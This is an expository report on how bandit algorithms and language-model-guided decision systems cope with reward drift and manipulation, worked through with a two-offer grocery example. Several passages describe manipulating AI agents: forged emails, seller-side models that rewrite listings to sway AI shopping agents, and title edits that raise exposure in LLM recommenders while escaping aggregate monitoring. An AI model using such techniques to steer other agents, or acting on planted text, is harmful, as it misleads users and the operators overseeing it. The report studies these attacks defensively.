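# Robustness of language-model-guided decisions under drift and manipulation

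## What is being decided, and what can go wrong

Large language models are programs trained on huge bodies of text to continue a given text, called the prompt. They began as tools for writing and answering questions, but businesses now also use them to make choices or to advise the algorithms that make them. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) lists recommending products, adjusting an investment portfolio and selecting offers for customers as frequent problems of this kind in finance. Such choices recur, the best choice may change over time, and some people profit when the choice goes wrong. A decision procedure is robust if it keeps choosing well under these conditions.

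The mathematics of repeated choice is much older than language models. It is called the multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently.

### A shop with two offers

For example, an online grocer might show each customer one of two offers at checkout, cheap coffee (offer A) or cheap tea (offer B), and do this 10,000 times. Each showing is a round, each offer is an option (or arm), and the reward is 1 if the customer accepts and 0 if not. In this example, 30% of customers would accept the coffee and 40% would accept the tea, but the owner does not know these rates and can learn them only by showing the offers.

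When the shop shows a customer the coffee offer, it doesn't learn how that customer would have responded to the tea offer. This is bandit feedback, in which the shop observes only the reward of the option it chose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts it with full feedback. For example, an investor who buys one stock in the morning can look up in the evening how all the others did. Under bandit feedback, the shop has to explore by showing some offers partly to find out how good they are, even though this risks losing a sale.

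Without exploration, the shop can get stuck on the worse offer. Suppose it tries each offer once and from then on shows whichever has the better average. There is an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that the first coffee customer accepts and the first tea customer declines. Tea's average is then zero, coffee's can never fall to zero, and the shop never shows tea again, losing about 1,000 sales. With full feedback, the shop would soon correct this mistake using the same rule. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) shows more generally that always following the best average so far leads to a bounded total loss under full feedback, however long the game lasts, but to a loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds under bandit feedback.

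The usual measure of that loss is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the single option that was best in hindsight.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the shop shows A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Reward if the shop shows B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Offer the shop shows | B | A | B | B | A | |
| Reward the shop receives | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

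Always showing A would have earned 3, and the shop earned 1, so its regret is 2, or 0.4 per round. The owner cannot calculate this regret, because under bandit feedback the owner sees only the bottom two rows. Dynamic regret is a stricter measure that compares the shop's earnings with what it would have earned by showing the best offer in each round, which here is 4.

A learner is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round approaches zero. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the standard examples. One of them, Exp3, gives each option a weight that rises with its past rewards and usually picks at random in proportion to the weights. In a small share of rounds, it picks any option at random, regardless of weight. To compensate for the rewards it cannot observe, it divides each observed reward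 by the probability of the choice that produced it, so a tea sale counts tenfold if the shop had a one-in-ten chance of showing tea. With k options, n rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per round is at most 2.63 × √(k ln k / n). For the shop, this bound is 0.031 per round, or about 310 sales in 10,000 rounds. With full feedback, the bound is about 167 sales.

The randomness in Exp3 is essential because every deterministic rule fails in the worst case. Hartline's short proof uses an adversary who knows the rule and puts a reward of 0 on the offer the shop is about to show and 1 on the other. The shop then earns nothing in 10,000 rounds, while showing one of the two offers every time would have earned at least 5,000.

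### Where the language model sits

A language model can be the policy, meaning that it picks the action. The prompt lists earlier rounds with their results, and the model's reply, "A" or "B", is the decision. The model itself doesn't change between rounds, so all its information about this particular shop comes from the prompt, which is why it is called an in-context policy. The prompt can hold only a limited number of rounds. Berdica and colleagues describe how designers get such policies to explore by deleting past rounds from the prompt at random or by raising the temperature, which makes the model's replies more varied.

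In other designs the model advises and a separate algorithm makes the choice. A program built by Berdica and colleagues asks the model several times what each option will earn, adds the average of the replies to their spread (standard deviation), and picks the option with the highest total. If the replies for coffee average 0.38 with a spread of 0.02, and those for tea average 0.35 with a spread of 0.10, the shop shows tea (0.45 against 0.40), because tea might well turn out better. The model may also supply a starting guess before the first round, or signal when conditions seem to have changed. Bouneffouf and Feraud (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models*, add two other uses, suggesting rates of exploration and forecasting how rewards will shift.

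The model can also interpret the feedback that follows a decision. Bouneffouf and Feraud describe systems that turn reviews, chat logs and comments into rewards for a bandit algorithm. If a customer buys the tea and later writes that it tasted of cardboard, a person or a system has to decide what reward to assign to a sale followed by a complaint. The model may also have to judge whether a report is credible.

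Decisions that involve text don't always need a language model. Berdica and colleagues found that ordinary bandit algorithms, working on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), matched or beat the language-model methods in accuracy at a fraction of the cost. Results were more mixed in their simulated film recommendations. A conventional algorithm called LinUCB did best when the reward was a simple linear function of numbers, but when the reward depended on features of the text, a version of their adviser had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB.

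### Three causes of the same bad news

From round 5,001 on, the shop's records show tea selling to 20 customers in 100 instead of 40. This change in the records could have at least three causes.

The popular blend may have run out after a poor harvest and been replaced by a worse one. This is drift, a change in rewards or rules that is not intended to mislead the learner. Or the coffee roaster may be paying people to visit the shop and decline the tea, while real customers like it as much as ever. This is manipulation, which means deliberately changing the rewards, text or instructions that a decision maker sees. Or the shop may have shown tea so often that its regulars have full cupboards. This is a feedback loop, in which earlier decisions change later rewards.

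The sensible response is different in each case. After drift, the owner should switch to coffee. Under manipulation, the owner should stay with tea and ignore the figures. In the feedback loop, the shop would do better to alternate between the two offers than to stick with either one.

Theorists separate these cases by assumption. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) models drift with a decision maker who can neither observe the state of the environment directly nor influence how it evolves. The classical model that Hartline reviews is "stateless", meaning that an action affects the payoff only in its own round. A feedback loop violates this assumption. If showing tea in round 1 changes what tea would earn in round 5, the row for B in the five-round table no longer records what a shop that always showed B would have earned. Policy regret corrects for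 this by including how the environment would have reacted. For manipulation, theorists usually set a corruption budget, which caps the total amount by which an attacker may alter the observed rewards.

A working system gets no such labels. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) presents a two-option game in which either the payouts swap or the source that reports them starts to lie. Both cases produce histories that are identical byte for byte, and more rounds do not help because the reports would always be the same in either case. Everitt and colleagues had proved the general point in 2017. Telling the cases apart takes evidence about the source itself, so Nik Khah added one verified record, which shows an independent check of a single round beside the source's report. Under the game's rules, that record is enough to establish whether the payouts swapped or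 the source lied.

Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, identified the lying source every time, but it also labelled an honest source a liar in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. It answered correctly whenever the prompt stated the solution. Nik Khah allowed only a one-letter answer without written reasoning, and newer models that reason at length may do better. A model with this bias would still dismiss true reports that tea has stopped selling, and the grocer would go on offering tea.

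### What text adds

Suppose the cause is drift, and the shop has shown tea in all of the first 5,000 rounds and judges it by its average over all rounds. That average stands at 40% and falls slowly as worse results come in. It takes another 5,000 rounds to reach coffee's 30%, by which time the game is over and the shop has missed some 500 sales. Dynamic regret includes this loss, but ordinary regret does not, because either offer alone would have sold about 3,000 times over the whole period. A language model with thousands of old rounds in its prompt can make the same error. This report uses the term stale context for past evidence that no longer describes the present regime (a stretch of time in which rewards and rules stay the same).

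An email from the tea wholesaler, "the old blend is finished, the new one ships Monday", could save most of those sales. A language model can use the email as written, while a numerical algorithm needs someone to turn it into numbers first. Some of the gain is available without text. An owner who knew when to restart the count would need only about 64 rounds of tea for the gap between 20% and 30% to reach two standard errors, so much of the email's value is in the date it gives.

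Text can also supply information that is missing from bandit feedback. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) considers feedback that reveals the best action no matter which action the learner took. A customer who declines the coffee and types "I only drink tea" comes close to giving this kind of feedback.

The best measurements of the benefit come from forecasting, a related but different task. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a benchmark in which systems combine past figures with written evidence, reports that the correct supporting text roughly halved one forecaster's error compared with using no text. In *LEAF* (2026), another benchmark, descriptions of events improved the event forecasts of every model compared. But accurate text can also mislead. *World2TS* (2026) describes a forecast of demand after a storm. The storm plausibly explained the earlier figures,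 but the model wrongly assumed that outages would keep suppressing demand, and its error was 93.1% higher than without the text.

Whoever writes the text can also steer the decision. Suppose the wholesaler's email is false and the coffee roaster sent it in the wholesaler's name. If the shop believes the email, it switches to coffee at round 5,001 and loses about 500 sales, as many as the true email would have saved. Bandit feedback then doesn't correct the mistake, because a shop that no longer shows tea gathers no evidence that tea still sells. The shop would learn this only through forced exploration, which means showing the apparently worse offer at a fixed rate.

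Sellers already have this kind of access. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites experiments in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short textual nudges shifted the choices of several AI shopping agents by large and predictable amounts. It also cites a finding that changing only an item's title can raise the item's exposure in a recommender built on a language model while barely affecting the recommender's overall performance, so an operator who monitors only overall performance would miss the change. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes the choice patterns of such agents as systematic and exploitable. It also uses a second model on the seller's side, which receives the listings and market shares of eight products and rewrites one product's description to appeal to the buying model without inventing features. Such a description can be entirely true, so a check for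 false statements would not stop it.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents whose tools return faithful evidence, misleading evidence, or none. It identifies the main risk as misleading evidence that persists and keeps the agent from recovering, rather than a single misleading observation followed by accurate ones.

Putting a language model into such a loop raises two questions. The first is whether the decisions stay reliable when the best option changes and when other people gain by misleading the model. The second is which guarantees of bandit theory, and of online learning theory, its counterpart for full feedback, still hold when a language model picks the offer, advises the algorithm or supplies the rewards. For example, the ceiling of 310 lost sales assumes that Exp3 picks the offers and receives the real rewards.

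Research has made little progress on either drift or manipulation. For *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) screened over 300 papers and kept more than 100. They conclude that most work that uses a language model to help a bandit system deal with its environment still relies on simplified assumptions about how drift, adversaries and feedback loops arise. Few of the papers offer strong guarantees on regret, particularly for changing or adversarial settings, and those that do tend to assume a well-behaved environment or an accurate model. For instance, one method uses a language model's prior knowledge to shorten exploration, but its regret bounds depend heavily on that knowledge being right. Bouneffouf and Feraud, who surveyed the same field, also say the studies seem to overlook robustness under adversarial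 conditions.

The two surveys disagree about the remedy. Bouneffouf and Feraud think that upper bounds on regret would help make these systems trustworthy. Chen and colleagues think such bounds are so hard to prove that researchers should put practical effectiveness first. Their position is defensible for drift, since a long record in service will include many changes of season, stock and taste. It is much weaker for manipulation, because an attacker can study the finished system and choose a case that no test contained.

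## What bandit theory guarantees when rewards drift

Since at least 2002, theorists have proved upper bounds on dynamic regret under drift for algorithms that work on numbers alone. These bounds hold only if there is a limit on how much the rewards can change.

### Why ordinary regret is too weak

Suppose coffee (offer A) sells to 60% of customers in all 10,000 rounds. Tea (offer B) sells to 40% in the first 5,000 rounds and, after a better blend arrives, to 80% in the last 5,000. Always showing coffee makes about 6,000 sales, and so does always showing tea (2,000 and then 4,000), but switching from coffee to tea at round 5,001 would make about 7,000. Dynamic regret includes this difference of 1,000 sales, but ordinary regret again does not.

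For the exact definition, write μₜ(a) for the expected reward of option a in round t, μₜ* for the highest expected reward in that round, and aₜ for the option the learner plays. Over T rounds,

dynamic regret = Σₜ [μₜ* − μₜ(aₜ)].

Dynamic regret compares the learner with someone who knows every option's acceptance rate in every round but can't foresee what an individual customer will do. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) applied this standard to rewards that change abruptly. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) point out in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that the gap in total reward between the best single option and the best sequence of options can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

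### How fast the loss grows

If the best option could change at random in every round, past rewards would be useless and no algorithm could guarantee anything. Each guarantee therefore assumes a limit on change. One limit is on the number of regimes, S. Another is on the total variation, V, which is the sum of the largest changes in any option's expected reward from each round to the next. The shop has S = 2, and V = 0.4 because only tea's expected reward changes, once, by 0.4.

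| Limit on change | Worst-case dynamic regret | Size for K = 2 options and T = 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No change at all | about √(KT) | 141 |
| At most S regimes | about √(SKT) | 200 (S = 2) |
| Total variation at most V | about (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 464 (V = 0.5) |

These formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the last column gives the rough size of each ceiling, not the ceiling itself. For example, the ceiling of 310 lost sales for Exp3 in the previous section is the first row's 141 multiplied by 2.63 and a small logarithmic factor. The third row uses V = 0.5 because the theorem of Besbes and colleagues applies only when V is at least 1/K.

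The second row follows from the first. If someone announced every change, the learner could restart each time. Each regime would last T/S rounds on average and add about √(KT/S) regret, so S regimes would add up to about √(SKT). The hard part is getting close to this total without the announcements.

For the third row, Besbes and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better by constructing an environment that cuts the T rounds into batches of Δ rounds. In each batch, one option drawn at random has a mean reward of 1/2 + ε and the others have a mean reward of 1/2, so nothing learned in one batch helps in the next. If ε is about 1/√Δ, a batch is too short to identify the good option reliably, and the learner loses about Δ × ε = √Δ per batch, or T/√Δ in all. Shorter batches increase the total loss, but each switch uses about ε of the allowed variation V, so the T/Δ switches of size 1/√Δ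 must add up to at most V. The shortest batch that meets this limit has Δ = (T/V)^(2/3), and substituting this into T/√Δ gives V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Which limit is more useful depends on the kind of drift. For one large jump, counting regimes gives the lower limit. If tea's appeal instead falls a little every round, by 0.5 in total, then S is 10,000 and √(SKT) exceeds the number of rounds, while the variation rate is still 464. Counting regimes can also be too pessimistic when most changes are harmless. If tea fell from 40% to 20% while coffee stayed at 60%, the shop would have no reason to respond. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* addresses this with a procedure that counts only severe changes, roughly those in which the best option changes and the accumulated difference in reward is large.

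Under either limit, the average loss per round approaches zero only if change becomes rarer or smaller relative to the length of the game. When V grows in proportion to T, so does the lower bound of Besbes and colleagues. If a shop's customers change their tastes as much every year as the year before, no algorithm can bring its average dynamic regret to zero, though the shop can still limit its yearly loss.

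### What it costs to notice a change

If the shop never checks tea, it loses those 1,000 sales. Forced exploration can prevent most of that loss, but the shop loses some sales by testing tea while it is still the worse offer. The following calculation illustrates this with assumed numbers and is not a theorem.

If the shop shows tea in a fraction *a* of the 5,000 rounds before the change, it loses an average of 0.2 sales per showing, or 5,000 × *a* × 0.2 = 1,000*a* in total. If 50 showings of tea after the change are enough to reveal it, collecting them takes 50/*a* rounds. The shop loses about 0.2 sales in each of those rounds, or 10/*a* in total.

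| Share of rounds spent on tea | Lost before the change | Lost until the shop notices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 5% | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 50% | 500 | 20 | 520 |

Checking in 10% of rounds works best and loses about 200 sales in total. Checking in 1% of rounds is no better than not checking at all, because the game is over by the fiftieth showing. In a game four times as long, again with the change halfway through, the best share falls to 5% and the loss doubles to 400 sales, so the loss grows with √T, as in the second row of the table of rates. The owner doesn't know in advance whether a change is coming. If none comes, checking tea in 10% of rounds loses 200 sales over the whole game for no benefit.

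Garivier and Moulines proved that this trade-off is unavoidable, since any policy with very low regret when rewards are stable must have high regret for some pattern of changing rewards. Roughly, a policy with low regret in the stable case rarely plays the worse option, say N times in T rounds. If the game is divided into stretches of about T/N rounds, a typical stretch contains only about one of these plays. If the worse option becomes the best during one such stretch, the policy has so few observations of it that its records look nearly the same as if nothing had changed. It therefore carries on as before and loses the difference in reward for most of the stretch.

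The theorem states that a policy's regret over T rounds when the rewards change is at least a constant times T divided by its regret when they stay the same. The constant depends on how far apart the options are. Standard algorithms have regret that grows only with the logarithm of T when rewards are stable, so their regret after a change is at least of order T/log T, which is nearly proportional to T. The two regrets balance at √T, and no policy can keep both below that order. The result also holds for policies that choose at random.

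### Forgetting old rewards

The simplest defence is to erase the algorithm's memory at fixed intervals, whether or not the rewards have changed, as Besbes and colleagues do with Exp3. Their formula for the interval, (K ln K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), gives about 820 rounds for the shop with V = 0.5. A longer interval makes the estimates less noisy but more likely to be out of date, and the formula balances these two errors. The resulting upper bound on regret matches their lower bound up to a small factor that depends on K.

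They also simulated two options whose acceptance rates rose and fell in waves. They ran each setting 20,000 times, with games of 3,000 to 40,000 rounds. With V fixed, regret grew as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. With V growing as √T, regret at these game lengths grew as T^0.92, somewhat faster than the predicted T^0.83.

Garivier and Moulines reduce the influence of old rewards more gradually. They start from upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which score each option and play the one with the highest score. The score is the option's average reward plus an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for options with few observations. In *discounted UCB*, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, a reward from s rounds ago is weighted by γ^s, where γ is slightly below 1. For one change in 10,000 rounds, the recommended γ is 0.9975, so a sale from 400 rounds ago counts about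 a third as much as one from the current round. *Sliding-window UCB* uses only the last τ rounds. For the shop, the recommended window is about 607 rounds.

A window makes the shop check tea without a separate instruction. As old showings of tea drop out of the window, the allowance for tea grows until tea's score passes coffee's and the shop shows tea again. With the settings Garivier and Moulines used in their simulations and the window of 607 rounds, the scores balance when about 42 of the last 607 showings were tea. This is 7%, close to the 10% in the illustration.

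The bound on the number of wrong choices over T rounds has two main parts. The first is proportional to T ln τ / τ, because the algorithm must relearn each option in every window of τ rounds. The second adds τ for each change, because outdated rewards may take a full window to drop out. The recommended window length balances the two parts, and the bound then grows as √(T ln T) times the square root of the number of changes. The bound also gets worse as the options' rewards get closer together, in inverse proportion to the square of the smallest gap.

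An algorithm that never discards old results can be slow to notice that an option has become worse. In one of their simulations, three options had success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except that the third option's rate was 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. Ordinary UCB noticed the rise very quickly, because it had few observations of the third option and so gave it a large allowance for uncertainty. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first option, because 2,000 rounds of excellent results kept the third option's average high. Discounted and sliding-window UCB adapted quickly to both changes, but they were tuned using the true number of changes, which a shop would not know.

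Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that forgetting through periodic resets, sliding windows or discounts achieves the best possible order of regret when the total variation is limited. These methods have weaker guarantees when the limit is on the number of regimes, S, and actions have features or move the environment between states. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, note that a fixed window, discount or reset period had given at best a rate of S^(1/3) × T^(2/3) in these problems, even with S known, although √(ST) is possible.

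### Sharing weight between options

Exp3 uses weights rather than averages of past rewards, but the weights can become just as hard to reverse. If every reward took its average value, tea would need all of the last 5,000 rounds to make up the lead that coffee built in the first 5,000.

EXP3.S, which Peter Auer and three co-authors published in 2002, adds one step to Exp3. After each round, it gives every option a small, equal share of the combined weight of all options, so no option's weight can become too small to recover. Garivier and Moulines trace this idea to Fixed-Share, an algorithm Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998.

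With the recommended settings for the shop, and again using average rewards, tea's weight levels off at about 3.5% of coffee's. Without sharing, it would fall to about one 200-millionth of coffee's. After the change, tea catches up in roughly 700 rounds instead of 5,000. Before the change, the shop shows tea in about 5% of rounds, partly because of this weight and partly because Exp3 always makes a few of its picks at random.

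For m changes, Garivier and Moulines quote a bound on expected regret of 2√(e − 1) × √(KT(m ln(KT) + e)), where e is about 2.718. With one change and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1,300 sales, more than the shop would lose by never checking tea. The bound becomes useful in longer games. Over a million rounds with the change halfway through, it is about 15,400 sales, compared with a loss of 100,000 for a shop that never checks. The recommended settings again depend on the number of changes.

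### Detecting a change and starting afresh

An algorithm that can detect changes doesn't need to know in advance how many there will be. It can keep all its data until it detects a change, then discard them. *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) introduces ADSWITCH, which works this way. It estimates which option is best, then plays that option while periodically trying the others to check whether anything has changed. It was the first algorithm to achieve a nearly optimal bound without being tuned to the number of changes.

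Wei and Luo tried to extend this to almost any learning problem. Their method, MASTER, takes an algorithm designed for a stable environment and runs several copies of it on different timescales. For example, a block of 1,024 rounds has 16 slots of 64 rounds, and a new copy has about a one-in-four chance of starting in each slot. At any moment MASTER follows the copy with the shortest planned run. It uses short runs to detect large changes and long runs to detect small ones.

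Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the best option's reward. If a copy receives rewards far above the lowest of these estimates in the block, some option must have improved. If the estimates are far above the rewards actually received, something must have got worse. MASTER restarts in either case. Wei and Luo showed that it achieves a dynamic regret of about √(ST) or V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is smaller, without needing S or V as inputs.

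Two problems with this guarantee have since emerged. The practical one is that the alarm thresholds are far too high. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) calculated that both tests can go off only in games of at least 1.24 billion rounds, or 143 billion for two options with the settings that Wei and Luo propose. Both tests compare quantities between 0 and 1, but over the shop's 10,000 rounds the lower threshold is about 24, so MASTER would restart only at the end of its scheduled blocks, regardless of what the customers did. For games of up to about 4 × 10^14 rounds, the regret bound is also above T, so it rules nothing out.

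The other problem is an error in a lemma on which MASTER's regret bound depends, reported by Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) in *DARLING*. MASTER uses random draws to choose which copies start in a block. The lemma considers only cases in which the block has not yet ended, but a copy can set off an alarm and end the block, so the draws affect which cases remain. The proof still uses the original probabilities and treats the draws as independent. The three authors doubt that the error is easy to fix.

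They also propose competing algorithms, but the error doesn't depend on those. A different argument might still show that MASTER achieves the claimed rate. For ordinary bandits, the separate result for ADSWITCH still stands. The error matters more for the richer problems, where MASTER had seemed to settle the question.

*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the same group's alternative, Detection Augmented Learning, which has three parts. The base algorithm can be any bandit algorithm that works well in a stable environment. Forced exploration plays each option from a short list at regular intervals. The detector looks for a shift in the rewards of these options, and when it finds one, DAL discards the data and restarts the base algorithm.

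The detector tries every way of splitting an option's record into an earlier and a later part. For each split, it measures how much better two separate averages fit the record than a single one, and it raises the alarm if the improvement exceeds a threshold. Suppose the shop has shown tea 500 times at 40% before its rate rises to 80%. With the paper's practical threshold, and if results match these rates, the alarm comes after about 46 further showings, close to the 50 in the illustration.

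*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for this design. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most S times the base algorithm's regret over T/S rounds with stable rewards, plus the regret from forced exploration. The bound is the same for a learner that is told about every change. Another detector, perhaps even one that uses a language model, can replace the original as long as it rarely raises false alarms and needs few observations to detect a real change.

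The theorem has two conditions. Every change must noticeably shift at least one monitored option, and regimes must last long enough for the detector to collect observations before and after each change. The second condition is demanding. Under the paper's formula for forced exploration, which is meant for very long games, the shop would show each offer once at the start and then not again for about 24,000 rounds. In a game of 10,000 rounds, tea would get only one forced showing. The theorem therefore gives the shop no protection, and an owner who used the formula would rely on the base algorithm to try tea without being forced to.

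DAL nevertheless did well when compared with other methods on simulated problems with 50,000 rounds and on nine real datasets, including stock prices, clinical trials and clicks on news articles. It had the lowest regret or was among the leaders throughout, with the largest advantage when regimes were long. These results support detection and restart but provide little evidence about forced exploration. In the linear problems, with ten monitored actions, the formula gives a cycle of about 165,000 rounds, over three times the length of the game. The version of DAL tested also monitored the base algorithm's own choices, and most of the alarms must have come from those. The experiments also did not require regimes to be as long as the theorem assumes.

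A separate experiment shows how slow detection can be. It forced exploration much more often, and the detector used only the rewards from that exploration. Over 50,000 rounds with 9.3 changes on average, DAL detected 5.1 of them, after a mean delay of 1,624 rounds. When DAL instead chose which action to check, favouring those whose recent rewards gave the strongest signs of change, it detected 6.3 changes after a mean delay of 1,030 rounds, but regret was almost the same (3,083 compared with 3,055). Regret fell only in longer games, by 13% over a million rounds.

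No theorem yet covers DAL under gradual drift. Experiments with randomly drifting rewards compared it with WeightUCB, a discounting method given the true amount of variation. When rewards moved in the smallest steps, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one type of problem and 3.4 times in another. With large steps, WeightUCB did better in two of the three types. Under slow drift, rewards stay nearly constant long enough for occasional restarts to suffice, whereas fast drift makes the base algorithm's estimates outdated before the detector can reliably identify a change.

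The detector responds to any large enough shift in the recorded rewards, so DAL restarts after manipulation just as it does after drift.

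## What theory guarantees against corrupted rewards and reacting environments

If a shop restarts its learning after every apparent change, an attacker who knows this can fake a change and make the shop throw away good data. Guarantees against this need a limit on what the attacker can do, just as guarantees under drift need a limit on change.

### A budget for the attacker

The usual limit on corruption is the corruption budget C, which Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. Their motivating examples were fake reviews and click fraud. In one form of click fraud, a bot repeatedly runs searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement but never clicks on it, so the advertisement looks unpopular.

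In their model, every option has a true reward rₜ(a) in each round, and the attacker may replace it with a false one, r̃ₜ(a). The corruption in a round is the largest change to any option, and C limits the sum over all rounds:

Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C.

If the coffee roaster changes tea's reward from a sale to a refusal in 100 rounds, that uses 100 units of the budget, even if the shop showed coffee in most of those rounds.

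The attacker in this model acts before seeing the learner's choice. They know all earlier choices and the probability of each option in the current round, but not which option the learner will draw. An attacker who acts after seeing the choice can get the same result with far fewer changes. Suppose coffee sells to 30% of customers and tea to 40%, and the roaster wants tea to appear to sell to only 10%. A roaster who acts first has to lower tea's reward by 0.3 on average in every round, or 3,000 in total over 10,000 rounds. A roaster who acts afterwards only has to alter rounds in which the shop shows tea. If the shop shows tea only 300 times, about 90 false refusals are enough. The shop loses an average of 0.1 sales in each of the other 9,700 rounds, or 970 in total.

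### Why common algorithms are easy to steer

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who sees the chosen option and its true reward before the learner receives anything. They consider this realistic for large commercial systems, where one module picks the option, another matches it with the customer's response, and a third updates the algorithm. Someone with access to the data between these steps would have all the information needed for the attack.

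The proofs cover two common algorithms, UCB and ε-greedy. ε-greedy plays the option with the best average so far, except in a shrinking share of rounds, when it picks at random. The attacker can make either algorithm choose a particular inferior option in all but roughly log T of T rounds. The total change to the rewards also grows only as log T, so attacking a game of a million rounds requires about one and a half times as much change as attacking one of 10,000. The attacker doesn't need to know the options' true average rewards in advance.

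The attack requires little total change to the rewards because these algorithms learn efficiently. A good learner soon stops playing options that look bad, and the attacker alters a reward only when the learner plays something other than the attacker's option. Inflating the rewards of the attacker's option would require much more total change, since the attacker would have to alter the reward in nearly every round.

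Algorithms designed for hostile environments have the same weakness. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, a 2023 paper, proves that an attacker can make any no-regret algorithm, including Exp3, pick an option of the attacker's choice in nearly all rounds, while changing the rewards by a total amount that becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds. Exp3's ceiling of 310 lost sales for the shop remains formally correct because it applies to the altered rewards that Exp3 receives, and under those rewards coffee is the better offer.

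An attacker who must act before each choice can also do great damage to a standard algorithm. For example, *active arm elimination* shows all options in turn and drops any whose average falls clearly behind. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting about log T rounds at the start can make it drop the best option. It never shows a dropped option again, so it can't detect the mistake.

### What robust algorithms promise

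Changes that add up to C can shift an average of n observations by at most C/n, so a learner that knows C can add C/n to its margin of error before dropping an offer. This works whether the attacker acts before or after the learner chooses, but it slows learning even if nobody attacks. With C = 100, tea's average could still be wrong by 0.1 after 1,000 showings, which is the whole difference between the two offers.

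When the corruption budget C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of the elimination algorithm, or 13 in the shop example. They assign each round to one copy at random, choosing each copy about half as often as the one before it. The seventh copy handles about one round in 128, so on average it receives less than one unit of a corruption budget of 100. It learns slowly but reliably, and when it drops an option, all the faster copies must drop it too.

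*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents BARBAR, an algorithm that never permanently eliminates an option. BARBAR divides the game into increasingly long epochs. In each epoch, it shows an option less often if the option did badly in the previous one, and it ignores the results of all earlier epochs. The effect of a false reward therefore fades over the following epochs.

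The third approach is Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018). Like Exp3, it picks options at random, favouring those with better past results. But as an option falls behind, its probability shrinks roughly with the inverse square of the deficit, much more slowly than the exponential decline in Exp3. In one of the paper's simulations, the differences between options stayed fixed while the general level of rewards moved up and down. The regret of UCB and Thompson sampling, another standard algorithm, grew nearly linearly, while that of Tsallis-INF grew only logarithmically.

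The table compares the three guarantees. Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best option and a worse one. Σ(1/Δ) is the sum of 1/Δ over all worse options, which is 10 for the shop. The formulas omit constants.

| Algorithm | Regret without corruption | Added by corruption | Added for the shop if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of elimination | log T × log(KT) × Σ(1/Δ) | KC × log(KT) × Σ(1/Δ) | about 19,800 |
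| BARBAR | log²(KT) × Σ(1/Δ) | KC | 200 |
| Tsallis-INF | log T × Σ(1/Δ) | √(C × log T × Σ(1/Δ)) | 96 |

The first bound is useless for the shop, because 19,800 exceeds the number of rounds. The second is much lower if we ignore constants, but they matter here. With the settings that Gupta and colleagues publish, BARBAR's first epoch would last at least 10,900 rounds for two options. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the shop would therefore choose between coffee and tea at random throughout and lose about 500 sales.

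No algorithm can achieve the third bound, which grows only with the square root of C, if losses are measured in sales to real customers. Lykouris and colleagues show this with two options, one that always sells and one that never does. If the attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess and loses C/2 sales on average. Gupta and colleagues give a similar argument and note that knowing C in advance does not help.

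Zimmert and Seldin avoid this limit by measuring regret on the altered rewards, so gains in corrupted rounds can offset the learner's losses in honest ones. Gupta and colleagues argue this is the wrong measure for click fraud and fake reviews, where only the honest responses matter. It would make sense if the shop actually received the altered rewards.

The result can still be turned into a guarantee about real sales. One step of Zimmert and Seldin's proof shows that the loss in true rewards exceeds the regret on the altered ones by at most 2C. Their worst-case bound for the shop, with all constants included, is about 483, so with C = 100 the shop loses at most about 683 sales. Always showing coffee would lose 1,000. The guaranteed maximum loss stays below that until C reaches about 260, or one false reward in every 39 rounds.

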